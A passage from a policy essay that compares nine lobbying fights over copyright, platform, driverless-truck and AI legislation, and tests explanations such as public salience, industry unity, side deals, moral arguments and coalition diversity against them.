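Dwidar's *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking* (2021) studied groups representing women, people of colour, Native nations and the poor. When these groups lobbied for their most disadvantaged members, working in a coalition did not by itself bring influence, but having diverse and well-funded partners did. The evidence on funding is less settled than the evidence on diversity. Better-funded coalitions had more influence in the published study, but not in an earlier version, covering 350 rules, that Dwidar described in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make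 Good Policy* (2019).

All of these studies have trouble separating cause from effect. A bill that is likely to pass attracts supporters of every kind, so a diverse coalition may be a result of the bill's good prospects. The effects of diversity and salience are also hard to separate, because European coalitions of business and non-business groups usually form on issues that already get media attention, according to *Lobbying makes strange bedfellows* (2017).

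### Nine fights side by side

The table leaves out the 2026 elections because candidates disagreed about many things and no single rule was at stake. "For" and "against" refer to the proposed change.

| Fight | Who sought change | Industry united? | Salience | Side deal | Moral case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMCA, 1998 | Rightsholders | No | Low | Telephone companies took one | Libraries and scholars, against | Law passed |
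| SOPA and PIPA, 2010–12 | Rightsholders | No | Low, then very high | None in time | Free-speech groups, against | Congress shelved both bills |
| FOSTA-SESTA, 2017–18 | Trafficking survivors and prosecutors | No | Medium | Large platforms took one | Survivors, for | Law passed |
| EU copyright directive, 2016–19 | Rightsholders and the Commission | No | Very high in some countries | Exemptions for small platforms and Wikipedia | Artists, for; free-speech groups, against | Law passed |
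| Hollywood AI terms, 2023–26 | Writers' and actors' unions | Yes | High | The contract itself | Writers and actors, for | Limits on AI use, no training ban |
| Driverless-truck bills, 2023–24 | Teamsters | Mostly | Low | Talks with the governor failed | Highway safety groups, for | Two vetoes |
| British AI training opt-out, 2024–26 | The government | No | High | Lords accepted a promised report | Musicians and writers, against | Ministers dropped their preference; no new rule |
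| California AI safety bills, 2024–25 | AI safety advocates | Mostly in 2024, less in 2025 | Medium | Sponsor weakened the bills | AI researchers and safety groups, for | Veto, then a weaker law |
| Federal preemption, 2025–26 | AI companies and the White House | Mostly | Low, then high | Several offers, none completed | Child-safety groups, against | No law by early December 2026 |

Nine cases cannot settle much. Even if each of the five factors were a yes or no, there would be 32 combinations, and the table could contain at most nine of them. Seven of the fights are American. The salience ratings are rough, and a rater who already knows the result can easily rate a case to fit it. The fights also influenced one another, since veterans of the 1998 fight helped to organise against SOPA.

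The choice of cases matters most when judging the effect of salience. Baumgartner and colleagues rated only seven of their 98 randomly chosen issues as very salient, whereas most of the nine cases here attracted a lot of attention at some point. If industries win mainly on issues that get little attention, any list of well-known disputes will leave out most of their wins.

### Which explanations fit

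People who wanted change got at least part of it in five of the nine cases, somewhat more often than in the random sample. That is unsurprising, because laws that pass are more likely to become famous. Stopping a bill did not always preserve the existing rules. California's truck companies defeated the Teamsters in 2023 and 2024, and then a state agency lifted its ban on heavy driverless trucks in 2026.

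The executive branch was on the winning side in most of the fights over legislation. The Clinton administration wanted the DMCA's ban on breaking digital locks, the Commission proposed the copyright directive, and Newsom's office helped write SB 53. The exceptions are British ministers and President Trump, who did not get the changes they wanted on AI. Newsom's vetoes are weak evidence for this pattern because he decided those results himself.

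It is hard to test whether unity helps an industry win, because in five of the fights established industries were on both sides and one of them was likely to be pleased with the result. In the other four, an industry was mostly united. Truck companies and AI developers got the vetoes they asked for, but Hollywood's studios made real concessions to the unions, and the AI companies have not won preemption. Dür and colleagues likewise found that business did worse than citizen groups whether or not companies agreed with each other. Mark Smith's research on the US Chamber of Commerce, which Baumgartner and colleagues discuss, suggests that this is because issues that unite all of business also tend to unite its opponents. The moratorium on state AI laws united governors, unions, musicians and parents against it.

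In the cases of SOPA, the Hollywood contracts and preemption, public attention was high and industry was defeated or forced to make concessions. The DMCA and the truck bills fit the other half of Culpepper's theory, because attention was low and companies got most of what they wanted. The European directive does not fit, because the industries that wanted it won while public attention was high. In Britain, the most prominent opponents of the opt-out included newspapers, which are themselves an established industry and could argue their case on their own front pages.

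The side-deal explanation fits the American platform laws best. Congress passed the DMCA and FOSTA-SESTA after the strongest opponents had accepted a concession. SOPA's sponsors offered a concession too late, and nobody has completed a deal on preemption. This explanation can become circular, because a bill tends to pass once those who could block it stop opposing it. But the telephone companies' power to block the DMCA was clear before the 1998 deal, so it is not inferred from the outcome.

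Two cases are clear exceptions. Wiener made major concessions in August 2024, but the governor still vetoed his bill, perhaps because the concessions won partial support from only one large developer. The European directive passed even though Google never got terms it could accept.

Having a moral case did little to distinguish winners from losers, because almost everyone had one. Librarians in 1998, highway safety groups in 2023 and AI researchers in 2024 all had respectable arguments and lost most of what they wanted. Survivors of trafficking did much better. Opposing a bill on trucks embarrassed nobody, but platforms may have been afraid to argue with survivors in public, which could explain the difference.

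The cases only partly support Junk's finding about diversity. It fits the broad coalition of 1998, which mostly failed when the public was paying little attention, and the broad coalitions that beat SOPA and the moratorium after public attention grew. But the 1998 coalition had its best success, against the database right, on an equally obscure subject. Actors, unions, AI researchers and Elon Musk supported SB 1047. Lorenz's measure would count that bill and the truck bills as successes because they got through their committees.

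### The two copyright protests

The European directive is an exception to several of these patterns. The fight over it resembled the one over SOPA. In both, rightsholders wanted platforms to do more about piracy, a mixed coalition of companies and campaigners opposed them, and millions of people objected. Junk's results suggest that both opposing coalitions had good odds, but only SOPA's opponents won.

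SOPA's opponents started with better odds than the directive's opponents. About seven in ten issues in the American sample had not moved after two years, while nearly nine in ten of the Commission's 2008 proposals completed the process. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the American sample includes ideas that never became bills, but inaction is still the usual result in Washington and an unusual one in Brussels.

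The directive also helps to explain why citizen groups normally do well in the EU. They might win because politicians listen to them, or because they usually want what the Commission wants. Many campaign groups opposed the Commission on this directive and lost, which fits the second explanation. A single case can't prove that explanation, but a win for these groups could have counted against it.

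The platforms were also much less popular by 2018. The defeat of the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement doesn't show whether this mattered. The same Parliament gave in to protesters that time, but the vote took place in 2012, when the platforms were still popular, and the treaty's supporters had no chance to revise it, so either difference could explain the result.

FOSTA-SESTA is more informative. Bills faced the same obstacles in Congress in 2018 as in 2012, but this one passed, even though the large platforms had opposed it at first. That favours the explanation based on the platforms' reputation. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because the bill concerned sex trafficking instead of films and the platforms had accepted a deal.

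A better test would be another large protest against a copyright bill in Congress, now that the platforms are much less popular. The 2020 streaming law might have provoked one, but it passed so quickly that opponents had almost no time to organise.
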